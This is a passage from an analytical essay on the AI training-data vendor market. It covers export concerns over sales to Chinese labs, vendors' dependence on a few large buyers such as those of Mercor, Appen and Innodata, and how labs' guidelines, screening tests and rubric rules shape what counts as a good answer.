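Dagher wants the United States to stop these sales. Dagher argues that expert training data is the scarcest ingredient of a modern model, and that American vendors produce the best data because they have spent years learning from the labs' repeat orders. China's own vendors are far behind, so each sale gives a Chinese lab something it would struggle to make at home. Hardly any American law prevents the sales. The Justice Department restricts the sale of Americans' personal data to China, but its rule exempts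 data that doesn't relate to an individual, which includes most tasks and environments.

Dagher proposes extending that rule. Vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers at all, and before selling to anyone else they would have to find out who owned the customer and what the data was for. One objection is that data is easy to copy and hard to police. Dagher replies that checking customers is practical because vendors have only a handful of well-known ones, and that existing law would pay rewards to contractors who reported violations. Some data would still get through, but Dagher thinks it is worthwhile to make it harder to obtain.

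Much depends on how quickly Chinese vendors could replace the American ones. Dagher quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Investors now seem keen to build one. According to 硅星人, UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly seeking about $300 million in September at a $2.5 billion valuation. A ban would give such companies more customers. It would also make American vendors more dependent on American labs, though only slightly in Mercor's case if the Chinese share is as small as Mercor says.

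UniPat may also repeat Scale's problem. Alibaba was reportedly due to lead the investment, with Tencent joining, and both companies train their own models. Any other Chinese lab that ordered from UniPat would then have to trust a vendor partly owned by two of its rivals. The same concern can arise across borders. ARI warns that foreign investors in American annotation firms might gain access to valuable data.

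Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to win more customers in the region, including Chinese model developers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

In early December 2026, founders of the rival vendors Micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, citing Forbes. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it had such customers but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue. He denied that Mercor had helped anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The critics had a commercial interest, since American labs that lost trust in Mercor would need another vendor.

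Foody's figure doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 2%, because the two may cover different periods. Neither figure shows how much the sales helped the buyers, because a customer can account for a small share of a vendor's sales and still get a lot of training material. One percent of $2 billion is $20 million. Dagher, citing Epoch AI, puts the price of a faithful copy of a Slack-style workplace at about $300,000, so $20 million would buy more than sixty of them.

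### New data and old secrets

Selling new work to a lab's competitor is different from passing on the lab's secrets, and Foody's denial concerns something closer to the second. Some cases between the two are less clear.

| What the second lab receives | Does it contain the first lab's secrets? |
|---|---|
| New tasks that the vendor's experts wrote for it | No |
| An off-the-shelf environment that any lab can buy | Not directly, though the first lab's requests may have shaped it |
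| An adapted version of the first lab's custom environment | Probably |
| The first lab's rubrics, plans or model answers | Yes |

A vendor can substantially improve a Chinese model without using anyone's secrets. In September 2026 Mercor published a guide describing how its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor has a commercial reason to publish a flattering result, and EconoTimes notes that the guide doesn't identify any purchase by Alibaba. Even so, if new tasks alone can improve a model this much, better results at a Chinese lab aren't evidence that its vendor leaked anything.

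Copying a model usually means distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of doing this to Claude on a large scale. Distillation could also happen through a vendor, because vendors now use frontier models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts. Foody has confirmed that Mercor spends more on AI models' output than on its employees. If a vendor sold a Chinese lab worked answers that Claude had written, the lab would be training on Claude's output whether or not it knew. Environments carry less of this risk, because the buyer's own model produces the attempts. The sales to Alibaba that ChinaTalk described were of environments, so they don't by themselves support the charge of copying.

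The second row of the table is probably the hardest to police. Forbes reported that ready-made data may save Chinese labs time testing training methods. This makes sense if American labs have already done some of the testing. They try many kinds of environment, complain about the bad ones and buy more of the good ones, so the vendor's catalogue comes to reflect what worked. A later buyer benefits from those lessons without the vendor handing over any documents.

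A lab can keep an environment from its rivals by buying exclusive rights, which Dagher reports cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If the non-exclusive price were $300,000, exclusive rights at four and a half times that price would bring the vendor $1.35 million. The vendor would do better to accept that deal if it expected only three ordinary sales, worth $900,000, but not if it expected six, worth $1.8 million. New customers in China therefore make secrecy more expensive for American labs. An exclusive contract protects only that environment, so the vendor may still be free to build a similar one for someone else.

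### People who change sides

Contracts and security measures also can't stop people at a labelling firm from learning what its customers order. When Wang went to Meta, he took with him years of knowledge about what Scale's customers had ordered, and he told Scale's staff that he would bring a few of them along.

People also move from labs to vendors. On November 18, 2026, Foody announced that Jason Wei was leaving Meta for Mercor, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026). Wei was first author of the paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, then spent a year at Meta, and would be Mercor's chief scientist, according to *AI丨Meta TBD Lab研究員Jason Wei過檔招聘初創Mercor* in the Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞. A researcher with recent experience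 inside three developers now helps run a company that sells to their competitors.

A lab has little control over where its knowledge goes. Meta suspended its contracts with Mercor in the spring, reportedly to protect its secrets, and in the autumn Wei, one of its researchers, joined Mercor. Nothing suggests that Wei has disclosed anything confidential, and he presumably has a legal duty not to. But a researcher who has seen which kinds of data improved a model and which were useless still knows this after changing jobs. That knowledge would help him design better products at Mercor, and every lab that bought them would benefit.

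Similar careers are common in the trade. Edwin Chen worked as an engineer at Google and Meta before he founded Surge, and UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, previously trained models and prepared training material for Qwen. Such experience can help vendors influence labs, because a lab has some reason to listen when a vendor whose chief scientist has trained frontier models says that its specification is poor. When he joined Mercor, Wei said that data would shape where AI goes next as more companies train their own models.

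### What a neutral vendor leaves undecided

A vendor that no lab owned, that never leaked and that offered every lab the same terms would protect the labs well from one another. Governments might be less happy with it, since Dagher's complaint is that vendors treat Chinese labs much like any other customer.

People outside the industry would gain less from a neutral vendor, because the labs would still set the training goals. If every lab ordered the stingy version of the refund environment, the vendor would build one for each of them, and shoppers would lose out whichever model they dealt with.

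Good secrecy could even make this harder to notice. A vendor with six customers might be the only organisation to know that all six had asked for the same thing, and its contracts would forbid it from telling anyone.

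## Dependence on a few large buyers

A vendor that no lab owns can still depend on labs for almost all of its income. A lab that could withdraw a large part of that income can put pressure on the vendor without owning any shares in it. The pressure depends partly on how many other customers the vendor has, and those figures are public for a few firms.

### How few buyers there are

The Verge estimated that AI developers bought more than $10 billion of training data from vendors in 2025, and that about five companies made most of the purchases. If each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year, as ARI estimates, five labs would account for only about half of that total. Either the largest buyers spend more than ARI estimates, or they made only a small majority of the purchases.

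Mercor's accounts give the closest view of a large vendor. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, and Mercor passes about two thirds of it to its contractors, according to 茄子. Its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, was 33% in the second quarter, up from about 27% in 2025.

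*Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* describes this concentration as a risk to Mercor's business. But the 91% figure combines all the model makers, including newer ones such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, so it doesn't show how much Mercor depends on any one of them.

Mercor expects to rely less on model makers. It told investors that AI start-ups and large companies in other industries would bring in more revenue than model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share would be below a third by 2030. Its fundraising documents already list the financial firms Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers. Mercor later raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

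The forecast is ambitious. The research firm Sacra estimates that by the end of October 2026 Mercor's gross revenue had reached an annual pace of $3 billion. If model makers still supplied 91% of that, they were paying about $2.7 billion a year and all other customers about $270 million. If model makers kept spending the same amount, the other customers would have to pay about $5.5 billion a year, twenty times as much as now, to bring the model makers' share down to a third. The share could also fall because the labs bought less, but Mercor's investors probably wouldn't want that.

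Among publicly traded vendors, Innodata depends most visibly on one customer. Its annual filing for 2025 shows that a single customer supplied about 58% of its revenue, up from 48% the year before, and that no other customer supplied as much as 10%. Innodata's *48% Full-Year Revenue Growth and Strong Q4 Results* reports 2025 revenue of $251.7 million. These figures imply that the large customer accounted for about four fifths of the year's growth, while sales to everyone else grew by about 20%. Innodata became more dependent because its main customer kept ordering more, and few vendors would turn down such orders to avoid relying on one customer.

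The Australian vendor Appen also depends on a few customers. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), five customers supplied 74.3% of its revenue of $230.8 million, up from 67.3% in 2024. TaskUs, an outsourcing company that does AI data work alongside other services, is less dependent on its largest clients. According to MarketBeat's report on the TaskUs earnings call, the largest client supplied 26% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025, and the ten largest together supplied 59%. The largest client's share is still well above the 15% at which the accountants' code starts to restrict the auditor of a listed company.

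### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each buyer's percentage share and adding up the results. If four buyers make 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all purchases, this index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. With ten buyers at 10% each it is 1,000, and with a single buyer it is 10,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large shares, so the 40% buyer contributes more than half of the 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized buyers that would give the same index, which is about 3.3 for the four buyers and ten for the ten.

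The same sum works for one vendor's customers. Vendors publish only some of their customers' shares, but those are enough to calculate a minimum for the index.

| Vendor | Period | Published shares of revenue | Lowest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innodata | 2025 | one customer 58% | 3,364 |
| Appen | 2025 | five customers 74.3% | about 1,100 |
| TaskUs | last quarter of 2025 | one customer 26%, ten 59%, twenty 72% | about 810 |
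| Mercor | first half of 2026 | all model makers 91% | unknown |

Innodata's minimum is 58 squared. Its true index can't be much higher, because customers below 10% each could add at most about 400. Appen's minimum applies if its five largest customers are the same size. If one is much larger than the others, the true index could be far above 1,100.

The index treats customers' decisions as independent, which is a weakness in this trade because labs read the same research and often want the same things at about the same time. When models learned to write ordinary demonstrations as well as people could, every lab had less reason to buy human-written ones. A vendor that sold only those demonstrations would have been in nearly as much trouble with ten equal-sized customers as with one.

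Public records can't fill the gaps in the table. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model extracted which organisations supplied, funded or worked with one another. The data part of the resulting map contains 559 companies and has a concentration index of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1 (260 on the scale used above). That is as concentrated as a market of 38 equal companies, and less concentrated than computing hardware (0.054) or models (0.036).

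A market in which about five buyers make most of the purchases should score far higher than 260. The score is low mainly because Cen and colleagues counted relationships instead of money, so a billion-dollar contract and a small trial order can carry the same weight. They expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. Their data category is also wider than labelling, and one of its best-connected companies is Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing data. Public documents also leave out private deals, which include most orders for training data.

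The records also go out of date quickly. One example in the paper shows Scale AI supplying Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, based on articles published in June 2025, just before reports that these customers were pulling back. The extraction seems fairly accurate. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status. So the map is useful for seeing who has dealt with whom, but it can't show whether a vendor would survive losing a customer.

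### The argument from dependence

Concentration matters for independence because of an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. One buyer supplies a large share of the vendor's revenue.
2. The buyer can cheaply move the work to another vendor or do it in-house.
3. The vendor can't replace the buyer quickly.
4. So the vendor does what the buyer asks, even when it would rather not.

The conclusion needs all three premises. A large customer has little leverage if it has no other vendor to turn to, or if the vendor has other customers waiting. The conclusion also holds only if the buyer would leave over the matter in dispute. The revenue figures support only the claim about large shares. That support is strong for Innodata, but for Mercor it depends on how the 91% is divided.

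### What leaving costs the lab

On paper, customers can easily leave a data-labelling firm. Innodata says its customers can generally end their agreements with 30 to 90 days' notice, and some projects with less. They usually have no obligation to place another order. It also says that new competitors face relatively few barriers, and that it competes with its customers' own staff.

Switching vendors is harder for a lab in practice than the contracts suggest. A new vendor has to recruit and screen people, learn the lab's standards and spend the early weeks on calibration. This may not take long for simple tasks, but when a project needs several hundred specialists in a narrow field, the old vendor may already have found most of the willing ones, and the new vendor would have to find them again.

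Labs keep these costs down by using several vendors at once. If a second vendor already knows the lab's standards, the lab can shift work to it from the first without an announcement. This probably helped Google discuss moving its work from Scale within days of Meta's purchase.

When a lab pays Mercor $30 million, about $20 million goes to the contractors and Mercor keeps $10 million, which has to cover recruitment, checking, software and management. A lab that did the work in-house and paid the contractors the same would save money only if it could do all of that for less than $10 million.

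The lab would have a stronger reason to hire the experts itself if Mercor's margins rose as the company forecasts. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, Mercor would keep almost $17 million of the lab's $30 million. The higher margin wouldn't strengthen the lab's reason to hire directly if it came from products that the lab couldn't easily copy, or from environments that Mercor built once and sold to several customers. Mercor's purchase of the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 suggests that it hopes for something like this.

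A lab's bargaining power also depends on timing, and is greatest before it places an order and weakest when a training run is waiting for the data. Suppose that changing vendors would delay a new model by a month, and that the delay would cost the lab $50 million. The lab won't leave to save $2 million or to win an argument about a few criteria in a rubric. Between training runs, with another vendor ready to start, it might leave for either reason.

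### Hold-up

A vendor can also weaken its bargaining position by spending money on something useful only to one customer. The customer can then demand better terms, knowing that the vendor has already spent the money. Economists call this problem hold-up.

For example, a vendor agrees to fill an order for $26 million. It expects to pay contractors $20 million and to spend $3 million on software and training that fit only this lab's guidelines, which would leave a profit of $3 million. Once the vendor has spent the $3 million, the lab says it will pay only $21 million. If the vendor refuses, it loses the $3 million. If it accepts, it earns $1 million more than the contractors cost and loses $2 million overall. The vendor is therefore better off accepting, although it would never have taken the job at that price before spending the $3 million.

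The lab could use the same leverage to change the content of the work. It might keep the price at $26 million but ask the vendor to rewrite every rubric to a looser standard, or to drop a review that the vendor considered necessary. A vendor that cares only about profit will agree as long as doing so costs it less than losing the order.

Innodata describes both parts of the hold-up problem in its filing. It normally invests in people and technology before the revenue arrives, and it warns that major customers may ask it to change key terms or lower its prices as a condition of further business. American companies have to tell investors about such risks, so the warning doesn't show that Innodata's main customer has made these demands.

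Vendors protect themselves by investing in assets that can serve any customer. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList, and a lawyer recruited for one lab's project can work on another's. Innodata's customers generally keep the data made for them, but Innodata keeps its general methods and can reuse them. An off-the-shelf environment is safer still, because no single customer can make it worthless by cancelling.

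Hold-up can also work against the lab. A lab that has scheduled a training run around one vendor's delivery would find it expensive to drop that vendor, who could then ask for more money or more time. Both sides usually expect to do business again, which discourages them from taking advantage of each other this way. If a lab cut prices halfway through its projects, vendors would soon ask it for more money upfront.

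### What losing a buyer costs the vendor

Losing a customer hurts a vendor less than the customer's share of revenue suggests, because much of that revenue goes to contractors. The table shows a hypothetical vendor with revenue of 100 that, like Mercor, pays about two thirds of it to contractors. The vendor loses a buyer that accounts for 30% of its revenue, and its overhead stays the same.

| | Before | After |
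|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 70 |
| Contractors' pay | 67 | 46.9 |
| Overhead | 25 | 25 |
| Profit | 8 | −1.9 |

The vendor goes from a profit of 8 to a loss of 1.9, which is painful but manageable. It could break even again by cutting its overhead by 8%, or by finding new customers worth 5.8, less than a fifth of the revenue it lost. The contractors do much worse. Together they lose 20.1 in pay, about two thirds of the fall in revenue, and they have no say in the dispute. Some of them may find the same work at whichever vendor the lab chooses next.

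A vendor with these costs can lose any one buyer that provides less than 24% of its revenue and still make a profit. That threshold is the profit of 8 divided by the 33 left after contractors' pay. The risk to Mercor therefore depends on how its 91% is divided among buyers. If seven model makers each provided 13% of revenue, the invented vendor could lose any one of them and still make a profit of 3.7. If one of them provided 50%, losing it would leave the vendor with a loss of 8.5.

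Losing a buyer also does more harm to a vendor whose costs are hard to cut. Innodata had 10,020 full-time employees at the end of 2025, and a company can't stop paying employees as quickly as it can stop giving work to contractors. Vendors that build environments also have to pay engineers before anyone buys. If the invented vendor paid contractors only 44 and spent 48 on overhead, its profit would still be 8, but losing a buyer that supplied more than about 14% of its revenue would push it into a loss. Vendors that move from selling people's time to selling software may therefore gain more say over the product but become more vulnerable to losing a customer.

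Savings help a vendor refuse a large customer's demands. Sacra estimates Mercor's revenue at $3 billion a year, so a customer providing 30% of it would pay $900 million a year, of which Mercor would keep about $300 million at its second-quarter margin. The $750 million Mercor raised could replace that income for about two and a half years if it spent the money on nothing else, but its investors presumably have other plans for it. A company valued at $20 billion for its growth might also be reluctant to lose a large customer over a principle, even if it could easily survive the loss.

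### Appen after Google

Appen lost a large buyer in March 2024, when Google ended its global services agreement with the company, according to Appen's half-year results (Appen, 2025). Appen's 2024 revenue was $234.3 million with Google and $220.9 million without it, so Google paid about $13.4 million that year before it left. At that pace it would have paid roughly $54 million over a full year, about a fifth of Appen's sales. Google may already have been cutting its orders, in which case its share was once larger.

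Appen survived, but it lost $20.0 million in 2024 and $21.8 million in 2025. Financing brought in a net $37.7 million in 2024, equal to more than two thirds of the cash Appen held at the end of that year. Because the company had no debt, most of this money must have come from shareholders.

Appen's business outside China has continued to shrink. Even with Google left out of the comparison, revenue there fell 21% in 2025, to $127.9 million. In the first half of 2026 it fell another 27% from a year earlier, to $43.7 million, although the second quarter was better than the first (Appen, 2026). The company did not announce its first deals with two new makers of foundation models until the first quarter of 2026, two years after Google left (Appen, 2026).

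Appen survived a customer's departure by replacing the lost revenue largely with orders from Chinese technology companies. Its revenue in China rose from $58.9 million in 2024 to $102.9 million in 2025, and made up almost two thirds of the company's sales in the first half of 2026. But Appen has become more dependent on a few other customers, and its five largest now supply a bigger share of its revenue than before.

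Appen's loss of Google only partly supports the premise that vendors can't replace a big buyer quickly. Appen's sales to other customers outside China fell in 2025, which Google's departure doesn't explain. Appen blames the timing and size of large language-model projects in the American market. It had also built its business on older kinds of work, such as judging search results, and generative AI supplied only a third of its revenue in 2025. Mercor's annualized revenue, by contrast, rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in June 2026, by Sacra's estimate, even though Meta had suspended its work with Mercor in the spring. A vendor that loses a buyer can move its experts to another lab's project if their skills are in demand, but it may find no buyer for skills that are becoming outdated.

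### Signs of pressure

Appen's account of its own risks shows how a dependent vendor behaves. Appen says that its large customers can rapidly change their spending priorities, that this risk grew in 2025, and that it must therefore remain "highly adaptive and aligned with their evolving strategies". It places dedicated teams inside its main customers and has revised its prices to compete. All of this is ordinary good service, but it leaves little room for a vendor to tell a customer that its strategy is wrong.

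Even a late payment from a large customer can matter to a labelling firm. A major customer was due to pay Appen $10 million in December 2024 but paid in the first week of January. The sum was equal to 18% of the cash Appen held at the end of 2024, though nothing suggests that the customer meant any harm by paying late.

Appen's surveys suggest that contractors may bear some of the strain. Appen asks both customers and contractors whether they would recommend the company, then subtracts the percentage who wouldn't from the percentage who strongly would. In 2025 the customers' score rose from 57 to 68, while the contractors' score fell from 33 to 22. One year's change in two surveys is weak evidence, and contractors may have been unhappy for reasons unrelated to customers' demands. Still, a vendor that fears losing its customers more than its workers would probably get scores like these.

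Customers can also cut back without making any threat. Quartr's *Taskus (TASK) Q4 2025 earnings summary* reports that TaskUs expected slower growth in 2026, mainly because its largest client was automating work. TaskUs expected revenue from the rest of its twenty largest clients to grow by about 15%. It could have done everything its largest client asked and still lost the work to software. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs were building their own data teams, and doing what a lab asks gives a vendor little protection if the lab plans to leave anyway.

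### Signs of strength

Vendors' margins should fall if the labs are squeezing them hard, and neither Mercor nor Innodata appears to be in that position. Mercor's margin rose by about six percentage points between 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Innodata's chief executive, Jack Abuhoff, said that the company beat its margin targets in 2025, when its largest customer grew to 58% of revenue.

Margins don't settle the question, though, because a vendor bargains with its contractors as well as its customers. Suppose a lab pushes the price of an hour's work down from $100 to $90, and the vendor cuts the expert's pay from $73 to $60. The vendor's margin rises from 27% to 33% even though the lab pays it less. Margins can also change with the mix of customers and projects. Appen gave this as the reason the share of its revenue that went to contractors fell by one percentage point in 2025.

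The labs' competition with one another is better evidence of the vendors' strength. Dagher reports that labs pay a large premium for exclusive rights to an environment, which they wouldn't do if they could easily get equally good ones elsewhere. Dagher also cites a count in which four American vendors hold most of the market, so a few large buyers deal with a few large sellers, and each side would find it hard to replace the other. This is hard to reconcile with Innodata's remark about low barriers to entry, unless it is easy to start a labelling firm but hard to run a big expert project well.

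Surge AI probably has the strongest position of any vendor. It passed $1 billion in annual revenue without outside investors, so its founder could turn down an order without pressure from shareholders to keep growing. That freedom comes from Surge's ownership and reputation, and doesn't imply that it has many customers. Surge doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its revenue comes from any single lab.

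Mercor may also depend on the labs as a buyer, which a list of its customers wouldn't show. TrustList reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries. If much of that money goes to labs that are also its customers, a lab in a dispute with Mercor could threaten both to stop ordering and to restrict Mercor's access to its models.

### When a vendor would give way

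All of these figures are about money, so they don't show whether any vendor has ever wanted to refuse an order. Vendors usually have no reason to. Dependence matters only when a vendor would rather refuse, for example because it thinks a medical rubric rewards dangerous advice.

Even then, the vendor doesn't have to give way every time. In the invented example, losing the 30% buyer costs the vendor 9.9, more than its whole profit of 8. But if a refusal carried only a 5% risk of losing the buyer, its expected cost would be about 0.5, so the vendor could afford to refuse now and then. Leaving would also be costly for the lab, so it is unlikely to give up a well-trained vendor over one rubric.

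The vendor has to guess how likely it is to lose a customer by objecting, however, and a cautious vendor will guess high. It may stop raising objections long before any customer has threatened it. This would be hard to detect from outside, because even the lab would not know that its vendor had disagreed. The size of the largest customer therefore matters even when that customer is reasonable, since a vendor that would be ruined by losing it will take fewer chances than one that would only have a bad year.

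More customers would reduce that fear, but they would help a vendor resist only those demands that one lab makes and the others don't. A vendor with seven equal customers can refuse one and keep the revenue from the other six. If all seven want the same thing, refusing means giving up nearly all of its business. Mercor may well survive the loss of any single lab, but with 91% of its revenue coming from model makers, it can't afford to refuse something they all want.

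## Who decides what counts as a good answer

A vendor can influence training data without refusing an order, because no set of instructions covers every case. Someone has to interpret the lab's guidelines, choose the people who will apply them, settle disagreements and decide which work is good enough. Specification independence depends on who does these jobs and how closely the lab checks the results.

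### The lab's guidelines

Labs usually write the guidelines for custom data themselves. OpenAI described this process in unusual detail for InstructGPT in 2022. Its researchers wrote the labelling instructions, revised them as they worked out what they wanted to measure, and answered labellers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Scale AI and Upwork supplied the labellers. The labellers' own preferences mattered too, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

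The lab reversed an important priority partway through. Labellers had to rank helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asked for something potentially harmful, the same helpful answer could win during training and lose in the evaluation. Only the lab's wishes had changed, so the labellers had no specification independence on this point.

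The labellers did have some discretion. In the evaluation, they could still prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was much more helpful and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one, such as a loan or medical advice. The researchers left them to judge what "much" and "slightly" meant. That discretion belonged to about 40 individual contractors rather than to Scale AI. A vendor gains influence of its own only if it trains its contractors to interpret such words in a particular way.

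### Screening and hidden tests

A lab can also influence judgements by choosing who makes them. OpenAI's researchers flagged a set of sensitive texts and ranked some model answers themselves, then measured how often each candidate labeller agreed with them. They looked for roughly 75% agreement on both tasks, and a score of 6 out of 7 for candidates' written answers to delicate prompts. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes a similar practice as standard: researchers keep only the labellers who agree closely with experts. A careful candidate with different views about what is offensive could easily fail such a test.

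OpenAI's screening doesn't seem to have produced a more like-minded group, though. A second group from the same vendors took no screening test, and its members agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened labellers.

A screening test can select people for care or for taste, depending on how close its comparisons are. *HREF* (2024), a study of how well models follow instructions, gave 50 candidates a ten-item test, required nine correct answers and recruited 16 people. Each item paired two answers that were easy to tell apart, so the test mostly caught carelessness. Closer comparisons would have selected people who shared the test-writer's taste. A candidate who agreed with the test-writer 73% of the time would have only about a 20% chance of getting nine or more right (0.73^10 + 10 × 0.73^9 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20).

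Vendors often run these tests. Surge AI screens applicants with sample tasks and then hides quizzes in their work, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles. But whoever writes the answer key decides which answers count as correct, and that may be the customer. Sacra's *Surge gains from independence and quality* describes engineers setting narrow requirements for Surge's workers and monitoring their accuracy on items with known answers. Contractors who know any item might be a test have a reason to give the answer they expect to be in the key, even when they disagree with it.

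### Settling disagreements

When contractors disagree, the lab or vendor can take a vote or have them discuss it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and that a majority vote of three labellers raised this to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. These figures come from different sets of comparisons, so they don't test voting against discussion directly. But discussion seems to produce far more agreement than voting does, which gives a lot of influence to whoever leads the discussion.

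To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most of InstructGPT's comparisons, so there was usually no second label to reveal a disagreement. Each contractor was therefore fairly free to use their own judgment on any one item, although one person's odd choices would have had little effect on a reward model trained on everyone's.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied how labelling firms settle such questions. They did several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling firms. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers. The other, in Sofia, used about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger labelling firms and staff at a Berlin company that used labelled images in its product.

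At both firms, workers usually took their doubts to a superior instead of settling them among themselves. In Buenos Aires, an annotator would ask a reviewer, who might ask a team leader, then the quality department and finally the client. When Miceli and colleagues asked people at the firms what quality meant, the answers amounted to doing what the client expects.

One of the Sofia firm's clients wanted labels for faces in phone photographs. The client had set the age bands and seven ethnic categories, including Caucasian, Chinese, Latino and "Afroamerican", and annotators had to fit every face into them. The annotators told the researchers that the labels were obvious. If they were unsure, the firm's founder said, they would ask the client, and "we usually obey everything that they say". The annotators mostly accepted the client's categories over their own readings without argument, because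 they had come to see the categories as natural.

Today's vendors may be less obedient than this study suggests. Miceli and colleagues chose firms with traditional management, partly because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there. The workers were also poor and easy to replace. A surgeon who writes medical rubrics has more standing to argue, and the lab needs the surgeon's knowledge. But the surgeon still works for a firm whose customer can reject the result.

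### Accepting the work and choosing what to use

A vendor learns what the customer wants when the customer rejects a batch. One reviewer in Buenos Aires was certain of an interpretation until the client called it wrong, and then concluded that "I had been wrong all along". Miceli and colleagues also found that large corporations sometimes give the same dataset to several labelling firms and compare the results. A firm that reads the images differently from its competitors may then look inaccurate, even if its reading is defensible.

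After accepting the data, the lab decides which parts to train on and how much weight to give them, and the vendor has no say. Labs rarely describe these choices, but researchers who reuse public rubrics have to make similar ones. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of machine-written rubrics, used 656 of the 1,100 tasks in *PRBench* and 1,704 of the 5,000 in *HealthBench*. It left out multi-turn conversations and tasks with fewer than ten criteria. It also dropped the chemistry section of a third expert-written set because some criteria were vague and the demands for numerical precision were inconsistent. These are sensible quality checks, but they meant that many experts' decisions about good answers had no effect on the results.

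### Experts who write rubrics

Experts who write rubrics probably have more discretion than other contractors, if only because they make so many decisions. HealthBench's physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. A buyer who can't spare that much time has to check a sample and rely on general rules for the rest.

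Those rules tend to be similar. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), annotators wrote about 10 criteria for each everyday prompt, and experts wrote about 18 for each science or mathematics problem. As in *PRBench*, every criterion had to be objective and self-contained. Together, a rubric's criteria had to cover everything without overlapping. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) gave its experts six such principles. They had to split any criterion that joined two conditions with "and", and they couldn't penalise the same error under two criteria.

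Such seemingly technical rules can change which answer scores highest. Suppose a doctor thinks a reply is useful only if it gives both the right drug and the right dose. Once the rules split this criterion into two parts worth 5 points each, a reply with the right drug and a dangerous dose earns half the points, although the doctor would have given it none. The doctor could add a separate penalty for dangerous doses, but the rule against penalising an error twice may forbid this, because the reply has already lost 5 points for its dose.

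Rules that favour objective criteria may also steer experts away from what they care about most. *Autorubric* (2026) found disagreement in 21.5% of judgements overall. The rate was 28% for criteria that called for critical analysis, such as assessing strengths and limitations, and 14–15% for criteria about enumeration and depth. The study sorted criteria by keyword, so the categories are rough. But a lab that insists on consistent scoring will probably get more criteria about whether an answer lists three warning signs, and fewer about whether its reasoning is sound.

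Sometimes the experts only comment on other people's criteria. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a chatbot project in which teaching experts reviewed the criteria for an AI judge. They disagreed with some of the judge's scores but couldn't test how rewording the criteria would change them. They made only minor edits, and the development team chose the overall evaluation method. For *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice the real problem in an office task, at least three language models drafted criteria under 20 design rules. The benchmark's author then picked the strongest criteria and resolved the conflicts.

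Even a rubric that experts write freely may not match how they work. *Rubricon* found that HealthBench's expert-written answers didn't score highly on its expert-written rubrics. Physicians may list everything an ideal answer could contain, then leave much of it out when they write to a patient. If so, a lab that trained a model on the rubrics would teach it to cover everything on the list rather than to answer as physicians do.

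### Instructions that became public

Most labelling instructions are secret, but reporters have obtained several sets.

| Instructions | Who wrote them | Who had to follow them |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for rating answers from the chatbot Grok | xAI | xAI's own tutors |
| Standards for acceptable chatbot behaviour | Meta | Meta's staff and contractors |
| Rule against skipping specialist questions | Google | GlobalLogic's contractors |
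| Approved and banned websites for work on Claude | Surge AI, according to Anthropic | Surge's contractors |
| Safety guidelines for chatbots | apparently Surge AI | Surge's contractors |

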